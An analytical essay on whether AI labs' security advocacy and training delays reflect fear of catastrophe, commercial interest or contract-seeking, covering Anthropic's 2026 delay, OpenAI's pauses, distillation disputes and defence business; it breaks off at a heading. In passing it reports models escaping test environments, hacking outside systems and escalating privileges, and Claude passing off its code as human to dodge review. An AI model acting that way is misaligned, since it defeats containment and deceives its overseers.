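On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the two main reasons were to improve the security guarding the weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its makers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

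Rojas reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. That may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, since good researchers are scarce.

Amodei disclosed two other delays in the same essay, but unlike the training delay, they had little to do with theft. As quoted by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause guards against malicious customers, and the limit on staff use guards against the model itself.

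#### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. EconoTimes reported the same disclosure from the prospectus on 19 November, the day the shares began trading.

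The filing didn't date the delay or name the model. It is probably the same delay, since the length and main reason match, and by late October Anthropic could easily have decided to postpone a run planned for November. If it was an earlier delay, the company has delayed twice.

The delay almost certainly happened, because a company is legally liable for misstatements in an S-1. The reasons given to investors in the filing differ slightly from those given to the public in the essay. Both include model theft, but the filing adds intellectual property and the essay adds alignment. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain all the reasons in the filing. It doesn't explain postponing a model to improve its alignment, though another commercial motive might, since customers pay for models that behave well.

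#### How much it gave up

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim has some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so they now improve about as much in six weeks as they did in twelve then.

But the six-week delay stops only the big run. Amodei notes that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, though "far from all" of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. On that estimate, researchers recover more than nine-tenths of the six weeks by finding improvements while the big run waits.

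Anthropic's other new restriction has a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that, if Anthropic maintained this while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how inadequate 14 days is. He had earlier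 compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

These critics are measuring how much safer the world gets. Judging motive requires estimating how much Anthropic expected to lose, which could be large even if the safety gain is tiny. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, so it averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would raise revenue by 10% (an invented number), launching it six weeks late would forgo about $0.8 billion. That is a lot of money, but only about 1% of what the company had just raised from investors. EconoTimes says Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow it against competitors and affect revenue growth, but according to Radar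 Digital, it didn't say whether this delay had changed any launch date.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). They opened 34% higher on 19 November and dipped below $83 the following week (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, citing Reuters). On the day of the essay they rose 15.9% to $106.45. The 980 million shares in the offering gained about $14 billion in value that day, which fits a little awkwardly with accounts in which the company sacrificed its own interests for its mission. However, a stock that had just swung by a quarter in a week might have risen anyway, and Amodei couldn't have known that investors would be pleased. The rise does suggest that investors did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm.

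#### Other reasons to wait

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic was merely between training runs, with its computers busy finishing other models. This is plausible because the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a lull in pretraining wouldn't be surprising. But Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that the delay was for security, and describing an ordinary gap in the schedule that way would be a foolish legal risk. Still, a company can slant its reasons more safely than it can invent an event. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

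Publicity is a weaker explanation than it looks. Amodei made his announcement 11 days after trading began, too late to help sell the shares. Lawyers may have chosen that date, because securities law limits what a company can say outside its prospectus during an offering. But the company first disclosed the delay in a passage of a long legal filing, and it could have given the delay more prominence there if it wanted praise. Amodei did use the delay for publicity afterwards.

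Pressure from investigators is harder to rule out. By mid-October the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that covered safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News. In tests of four Anthropic models, a misconfigured environment left them connected to the internet, and they got into outside computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and interrupted its riskier training environments. The incidents gave the company good reason to look careful. But they involved models getting out, and a company trying to placate investigators would more naturally have delayed to improve containment than to prevent theft, so the pressure explains the alignment half of the delay better than the security half.

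Amodei said that the company wanted to influence legislation. He presented its actions as a demonstration of its belief in five principles for a federal law, one of which would let the government block the training of models whose safety and security hadn't kept up. Voters had just punished the AI industry in the midterm elections, the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority, and the new Congress would be in session six weeks after the announcement. A lab that has already put a model on hold can tell lawmakers that the rule is workable and embarrass competitors who object.

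That purpose is compatible with both fear and a desire to write the rules. Someone who thinks the whole industry is going too fast should want to change the law, since one company stopping alone accomplishes little. Karpf points out that Anthropic leads the race it wants to slow. That is some reason to doubt its motive for supporting a general slowdown, which would tend to preserve its lead. But a delay by Anthropic alone gives competitors time to catch up, so the delay is better evidence of concern than the essay is. It is moderate evidence, because Anthropic kept most of its research going and can end the delay when it likes.

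### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026. According to Axios, on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A month earlier, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Under the new arrangements described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

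These pauses were meant to contain the model and had little to do with preventing theft. A day of pause was more drastic than a day of Anthropic's delay, because it stopped work already under way. The pauses are also harder to attribute to conscience, since OpenAI paused after embarrassing events, while investigators were watching. A company with no fear of catastrophe might well have done the same to limit its legal exposure. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay, and if that is true, the delay is more interesting as evidence of motive.

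### Anthropic's changing promises

A lab that fears theft should keep its security promises when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's record here is worse than its record on delays.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its protected systems. Weight files are so large that these limits give the security team time to notice a theft in progress. To its credit, Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, for a model that might not have needed it.

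About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders", which meant employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noticed the change and objected that safety policies aren't supposed to work by quietly weakening a requirement at the last minute. The exception is significant because disgruntled employees are among the attackers in RAND's SL3, and a former OpenAI engineer told senators in 2024 that hundreds of his colleagues could have stolen the company's best models.

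Anthropic may have had an innocent reason to change its security standard. Engineers can't work on a model without access to the machines that run it, and protecting weights from those engineers is among the hardest problems in the field. An honest standard is also better than one the company breaks. But a lab moved mainly by fear could have announced the change and defended it, or held back Claude Opus 4 until the lab could meet the old standard. Anthropic changed the standard when a major product was ready to launch, as one would expect if fear mattered to the company but the launch date mattered more.

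Later in 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued without relying on inside information that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the narrower version. Anthropic's weights are stored in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a model is only as safe as the least secure place that holds it. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which ought to include teams from these companies, since they compete with Anthropic. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop a determined attempt by a company that owns the hardware.

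Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including cloud services, and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. His reply didn't fully address Habryka's question, which was whether the protections would work against the owner of the data center. Outsiders can't determine whether they would, so Anthropic's promise is weak evidence of its motives.

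The biggest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the demanding measures into the second group. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security was not yet achievable. It replaced firm commitments with published goals, including ambitious research projects in information security. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

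Kaplan's argument repeats the racing argument, and someone who fears catastrophe could accept it. But if a company drops a promise once the promise starts to constrain it, the promise was always weak evidence of that fear.

Under its old policy, Anthropic had promised to wait, but the February revision left it free to carry on. It still chose to delay nine months later, which makes the delay slightly better evidence of concern. The revision also left Anthropic to choose the delay's length and conditions and the date of the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) is about right in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing at some near-term disadvantage to itself, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances.

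### Whether fear is a sales pitch

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, has objected that fear sells products. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that the model is powerful, and a customer such as a bank may pay attention only to the claim of power.

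Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the Californian safety law the company had backed exempted small developers. In September 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this drew accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". The later reply is a weak argument, because a company that was exaggerating for profit would write the same thing.

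The objection that these warnings are marketing is strongest against boasts about capability and weaker against warnings about security. Customers might want a model that can find flaws in any bank's software, but telling them that spies might steal the model from its maker is poor advertising, since they entrust that maker with their own data. Amodei also admits in his essay that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security for its next model than it had at the time, which a marketing department wouldn't have volunteered.

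If warnings of catastrophe help a company sell, they should also appear in the documents it writes for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing's warnings. But companies list every conceivable hazard there to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase proves little either way. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing closely, thought that Anthropic wanted to look like a normal company, so it played down the danger "quite a lot", played down its willingness to pay for safety, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

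Investors heard less about catastrophe than the general public did, which counts against the view that the companies use fear as a pitch to investors. It is nearly as much of a problem for Anthropic, because if its leaders think the technology might kill everyone, they should have told the people buying shares as plainly as Amodei told the readers of his essays. This evidence doesn't count against Sacks's version of the charge, in which the fear is aimed at lawmakers.

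Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" requires safety to help sales, because he wants competition to reward caution so that less cautious firms copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then almost always take an interest in the practice. Since commercial benefits are consistent with his account, the evidence that could distinguish it from Shoker's comes from occasions when caution lost money. The clearest so far are the model launches Anthropic delayed and the training run it has yet to start.

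## Protecting trade secrets as the motive

An AI company whose leaders expected no catastrophe would still guard its models, because it makes money by selling access to them. This motive explains why it would hire security staff, but doesn't by itself explain why it would raise the problem with Congress and the White House.

### What a lab can lose

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now leads CSET. Her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) divides the property at stake into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them.

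The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. Training methods, such as the order of the training steps, are easier to lose, because a researcher can take them to a new employer. Training data includes scraped text, but also examples that people wrote for the purpose and ratings of AI answers. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, though a thief can do little with them without access to an advanced factory.

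Toner gave three examples of theft:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google employee, copied large volumes of confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
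- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

The thieves took know-how, chip information and data, but according to Toner, none of them got a frontier model's weights. A company worried only about its property should have campaigned at least as hard to protect what thieves were actually taking. The labs' public campaign concentrated on weights, which are what a terrorist would need. That focus fits fear of catastrophe only slightly better than it fits protecting trade secrets, because weights are also the most valuable thing a lab owns.

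In May 2025, Anthropic dropped "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, after the Ding case had already shown what an insider could take from Google. That decision looks odd on commercial grounds too, although a company can guard against its own staff without promising the public that it will succeed.

### What distillation takes

Distillation can't copy a whole model. Toner says that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model in training a weaker one:

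- The stronger model writes practice problems, scenarios and answers for the weaker one to learn from.
- It reveals its reasoning step by step, and the weaker model learns to imitate it.
- It cleans training data by finding duplicates and errors.
- It grades the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, which tells the weaker model which strategies work.

Grading matters more as tasks get harder. Almost any model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after someone has translated it into another programming language.

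Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. To measure it properly, a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that Chinese companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't distil so much if it weren't worth doing. That is reasonable, but distillation is cheap, so it could be worth doing even if it didn't help very much. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

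### Why a commercial firm would ask for public help

A lab that cared only about its property would still want the government's help. It can hire guards and ban customers, but it can't read a foreign company's emails, arrest anyone or stop a competitor from buying American chips. Toner has no model to sell, but such a lab would want everything she asked for. She wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, the Justice Department to confirm that labs could cooperate against it without breaking antitrust law, and Congress to consider removing legal obstacles to intensive vetting of staff.

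The usual legal remedies are weak. A lab can sue a distiller for breaching its terms of service, but suing a company in China is unlikely to achieve much. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that courts haven't settled whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. Prosecutors might do better with computer fraud charges, because the distillers used false accounts, but an indictment would be hard to enforce against someone in China. When a lab bans the accounts, new ones replace them within hours. The article therefore recommends trade restrictions and then sanctions, which only a government can impose.

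The government also pays for them, while the lab receives a good part of the benefit.

### Private and social losses

A lab's security spending can still show whether it cares about more than its property. The test is to compare how much the spending is worth to the lab with how much it is worth to everyone:

value to the firm = reduction in the chance of theft × the firm's loss from a theft

value to society = the same reduction × society's loss from a theft

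Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a theft would cost the firm $5 billion in lost business and cost society $50 billion, including the firm's loss and the expected damage from misuse. A security programme that cuts the chance of theft by 10 percentage points is then worth $0.5 billion to the firm (10% of $5 billion) and $5 billion to society (10% of $50 billion).

If the programme costs $0.3 billion, even a selfish firm would buy it, so the purchase is not evidence of the firm's motive. At $2 billion, a selfish firm would refuse, but a public-spirited one might accept. Above $5 billion, the programme costs more than it is worth even to society. Only spending between $0.5 billion and $5 billion suggests a concern beyond self-interest.

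Requests for public help don't pass this test. Suppose the government could achieve the same 10-point reduction with a counterintelligence programme costing $8 billion. That is more than the programme is worth to society, but the firm would still ask for it, because it would gain $0.5 billion and pay almost nothing. A selfish firm spends too little of its own money on security and asks the government to spend too much. A lab would give better evidence of concern by offering to share the cost, or by telling officials that some of the help wasn't worth providing.

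Total budgets can also mislead, because a budget can be worth its cost overall and still include a measure that isn't. Suppose each percentage point cut from the chance of theft is worth $0.05 billion to a lab. The lab first spends $0.1 billion to cut the chance by 10 points, then another $0.5 billion to cut it by 5 more. In total, it has spent $0.6 billion on protection worth $0.75 billion to it. But the second measure was worth only $0.25 billion to the lab, half its price, so a selfish firm would have stopped after the first.

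The test also gets harder to pass as labs grow richer. If a theft would cost the firm $40 billion instead of $5 billion, and society's loss stays at $50 billion, the 10-point reduction is worth $4 billion to the firm. Self-interest then explains almost all the security spending that is worthwhile. Anthropic has grown so much since 2023 that a very large security budget now would be weaker evidence of concern for the public than a fairly large one then, unless the danger to the public had grown as fast as the business. An outsider applying the test to a real lab would need its security budget and its own estimate of its losses from a theft, and labs have little reason to publish either.

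### OpenAI's secrecy

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for secrecy before the security campaign had really started. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI attributed this to both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. (A 2016 email shows that its leaders were already planning to become less open.)

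The day after the release, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected that to change as models became more capable of serious harm.

This is unusually good evidence because Sutskever was speaking for a company that presented itself as careful, and putting safety first would have made it look better. He said it only four months before OpenAI promised the White House that it would protect its unreleased weights. But he was explaining why OpenAI wouldn't publish its methods, which is a different decision from how well to guard the weights. His forecast also leaves open the possibility that safety later became the stronger reason.

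OpenAI's next big tightening followed the success of a competitor. According to the Financial Times story summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the company had been improving its security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) lists the changes:

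- "Tenting", under which only people cleared for a project can see its code and data or discuss it.
- Fingerprint scans at sensitive labs, and stricter vetting of staff.
- Internal systems that stay off the internet unless someone approves a connection, with some of them physically cut off from outside networks.

OpenAI accepted these rules even though they made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. But most of them wouldn't have stopped the distillation it accused DeepSeek of, because a distiller sends questions through a customer account and doesn't have to pass a fingerprint scanner. OpenAI seems to have taken DeepSeek's success as a warning about Chinese competitors in general.

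The restrictions on internet access protect weights, so they fit both a commercial motive and fear of catastrophe. Tenting fits the commercial motive better. It had already kept most OpenAI staff away from o1, the company's first reasoning model, during development. Knowing how o1 worked would have been very valuable to a competitor but of very little use to a terrorist with no data centre.

### The distillation disclosures of February 2026

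In February 2026, three American labs accused others of distilling their models. OpenAI and Google published their accusations on 12 February, and Anthropic published its own on 23 February.

In a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI also complained of unauthorised resellers, Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot, and copied models losing their safeguards in areas such as biology and chemistry, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's account of the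 memo.

Google's account was more openly commercial. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called distillation a form of intellectual property theft and described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world and didn't name a Chinese lab. It also said that distillation mainly threatens the companies that make and sell models, and usually not ordinary users.

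Anthropic gave the most detail. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese labs:

| Lab | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
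| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20% | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic used technical records to trace the campaigns, in DeepSeek's case to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

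DeepSeek, the company that worried Washington most, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, that all three campaigns together produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek got roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens and MiniMax got more than 100 billion. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion tokens, so DeepSeek's share would have been a useful supplement but not enough for a whole model.

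#### Whether the timing shows lobbying

Three disclosures in 12 days look coordinated, and the labs share information about distillers. Anthropic said other companies had confirmed some of its findings. The labs also had something to gain in Washington, where the administration had just eased limits on chip sales to China. CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* noted that Anthropic called again for export controls when it made the accusation.

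The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Google's report was part of a regular series, with others in November 2025 and May 2026. A quarterly report has about a 13% chance of falling in any given 12-day period, so its presence in the cluster needs no special explanation. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately for about a year. Anthropic didn't date the campaigns it reported, so outsiders can't tell whether it published promptly or waited for a useful moment.

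The labs may also have been reacting to the same event. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) points out that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model, and that other Chinese companies were expected to release theirs around the Lunar New Year. An American lab would have spoken up just before those models appeared whether it wanted customers to see them as copies or was afraid of what they could do.

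OpenAI's memo was lobbying regardless of its date, because OpenAI sent it to a congressional committee. The labs' campaign seems to have worked. CNAS reports that on 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against "model extraction attacks". The next day the White House issued a memorandum condemning "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, the phrase Anthropic had used in February. But companies lobby out of fear as well as commercial self-interest, so the timing can't show which motive was behind the memo.

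In their disclosures, Google described the copying of its models as theft of property, OpenAI described it as free-riding, and Anthropic described it as a danger to national security. All the capabilities that Anthropic listed as targets were ones it sells or uses to improve its products, and none involved biology or weapons design. The commercial harm was therefore well documented, while the harm to public safety was inferred on the assumption that the copies would lack safeguards and that armies or criminals would use them. That inference is plausible, especially because coding skill helps with cyberattacks, but a company with only a commercial motive would also have had good reason to publish the same findings.

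Critics also noticed that the labs had trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security answers that the distillers used fraudulent accounts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military systems. These points may justify sanctions, but they don't make the labs look principled about intellectual property.

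### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Four months later Anthropic was accused of sabotage over Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers soon found a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document about requests for help with building frontier language models. Fable would answer them, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers without telling the customer. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

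The original wording, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, shows that Anthropic hid only its limits on frontier AI development. It told customers when it blocked distillation, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. Some accounts, including the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), describe the hidden limits as safeguards against distillation. But a customer who asks Claude to help design training software isn't copying Claude, so the hidden limits protected Anthropic's lead over competitors more than its secrets.

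Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that customers can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner. It still restricts flagged requests, but now passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the customer.

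The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies the restriction on safety grounds, saying that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It adds that Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. A later heading calls the limits "competitive use safeguards", which may be only shorthand but is an awkward label for a safety measure.

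Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, made the more precise objection that Anthropic was stopping others from using its best model for frontier research while using it for that research itself. He argued that if the company feared the overall pace of AI development, it should have restricted its own researchers too. Five months later, in November, Anthropic partly answered this objection with a small restriction, its 14-day wait before using new frontier models for such research.

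The restriction also depended on what a customer asked for, regardless of how careful the customer was. A lab worried only about reckless developers might have exempted responsible ones, much as Anthropic gave trusted partners a version of the model without the cybersecurity blocks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the motive may have been partly competitive and partly about safety, and considers both legitimate. That seems right, but competition explains the breadth of the restriction better than safety does.

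### Requests that trade secrets explain badly

Google's requests fit the commercial explanation best. In 2025 it asked for more sharing of threat information and for market-led security protocols, as would a company that wanted protection from theft and little regulation. OpenAI's requests for classified intelligence and relief from state laws fit nearly as well. Anthropic's support for binding rules on itself is harder to explain by commercial motives.

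Anthropic's support for public reporting is also evidence against this motive, because a company that thinks of its models as secret property would rather not explain them to outsiders. Toner warned senators that labs might use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. She listed what the public most needs to know, including safety test results, the goals that labs train their models to pursue, and how far AI has taken over the labs' own research. Anthropic has asked for disclosure rules, and its system card for Fable 5 includes some unflattering incidents. In one, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

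But Toner also pointed out that this information hardly overlaps with trade secrets. A lab can publish its safety tests and still keep its weights and training methods secret, so it gives up little by supporting reporting. Its support suggests a motive other than protecting trade secrets, which could be fear or a wish for a good reputation. A lab's willingness to share data on how far AI is speeding up its research would be more revealing, because competitors would like to have that data too.

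Defences against a lab's own models are the hardest to explain as protection of trade secrets. Some do protect property, such as those that stop a model from copying its weights to an outside machine. But OpenAI's emergency cut-off and Anthropic's temporary limits on staff use of one model mainly protected against the models' own behaviour. Anthropic's system card also assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers. A company that cared only about its own secrets would have no reason to study that risk, although a company that feared lawsuits from those developers might.

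## Defence and government contracts as the motive

To sell AI for classified US government work, a company needs a facility clearance, which lets it hold classified information, and personal clearances for the staff who will handle that information. Its software has to run on computer systems that the government has accredited. The company can't apply for the facility clearance on its own, because an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it.

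Government security approval is slow. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's later dispute with the Pentagon. In June 2025 the government also authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud work.

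A lab that campaigns for strict security advertises that it can keep secrets. It may also shape the requirements for government contracts. If security rules applied first to government suppliers, as Anthropic had proposed, a lab that already met them would face fewer bidders. Labs do use their clearances as a selling point. When the Pentagon called Anthropic's foreign employees a security risk, the company's head of public-sector business answered that its staff go through government clearance vetting, according to the news site AIChief.

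One problem with this account is that accreditation mostly protects the customer's data rather than the lab's model weights. Securing one helps secure the other, since a spy inside a lab's network might take either, but a lab that mainly wanted contracts would have talked more about customers' data than the labs did in 2023.

The Pentagon didn't require its suppliers to campaign for security. In July 2025 it gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an award as large as Anthropic's, although xAI had done little to promote the security of model weights. Meta began offering its Llama models to defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, when anyone could already download the weights. The labs couldn't have known in 2023 how the Pentagon would choose, so they may still have hoped that a reputation for security would help them win contracts.

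### Dates of the advocacy and the defence business

| Date | Security advocacy | Defence and government business |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2023 | Labs promise the White House to protect unreleased weights; Anthropic publishes its security proposals | OpenAI still bans military use, but joins Anthropic and Google in supporting a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
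| January 2024 | – | OpenAI removes its blanket ban on military use |
| May and June 2024 | OpenAI proposes six security measures | Anthropic starts making exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies |
| November and December 2024 | – | Anthropic becomes a partner of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and spies, and OpenAI of Anduril, which makes drones and defences against them |
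| March 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send requests to the White House | Defence users get Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work |
| June and July 2025 | Anthropic welcomes the administration's AI plan | The Pentagon makes awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI |

OpenAI's old policy forbade "military and warfare" uses. The new one still forbade customers to use OpenAI's tools to develop weapons or harm people, but it no longer ruled out other military work. OpenAI said it wanted to allow projects such as its DARPA project. Google made a similar change in February 2025, when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

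OpenAI promised to protect its model weights six months before it lifted its ban on military use, and a company seeking military contracts doesn't usually keep a public ban on military work. But the ban was gone by the time OpenAI proposed its six security measures in May 2024.

Anthropic must have been interested in secret work by about August 2024. It had its clearance before its quarrel with the Pentagon in February 2026, and to get it, it needed a sponsor and then 18 months of vetting. It was therefore already well on the way to becoming a cleared supplier when it asked the White House in March 2025 for classified channels to the intelligence agencies.

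These dates make contracts a more plausible motive for the 2025 requests than for the 2023 ones. Contracts could still have been a motive in 2023, because a start-up might have foreseen that governments would become big customers and spent years preparing. The advocacy may also have led to business that nobody had planned, because officials who met the labs to talk about Chinese spies also learned what the models could do.

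### What the contracts were worth

The awards were small relative to the companies' revenue. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's when it announced the award in June 2025. Anthropic's award ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the annual revenue rate of more than $5 billion that Anthropic said it had reached by August 2025. OpenAI's ran for about a year, and its ceiling was also about 2% of the company's annual revenue rate, then about $10 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the full $200 million would have been about one day's revenue for Anthropic.

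The government's goodwill was worth far more than the awards, because defence contractors and other agencies also buy AI. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures the government took in 2026 could cost it half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in that year alone. If that means $3 billion, it is 30 times the most the award could have paid in a year. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic was suing over the loss and had an incentive to overstate it, but even a tenth of $3 billion would be three times the most the award could have paid in a year.

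A lab that wanted government business had good reason to avoid quarrelling with the Pentagon, even over a contract it could easily afford to lose.

### Anthropic's refusal

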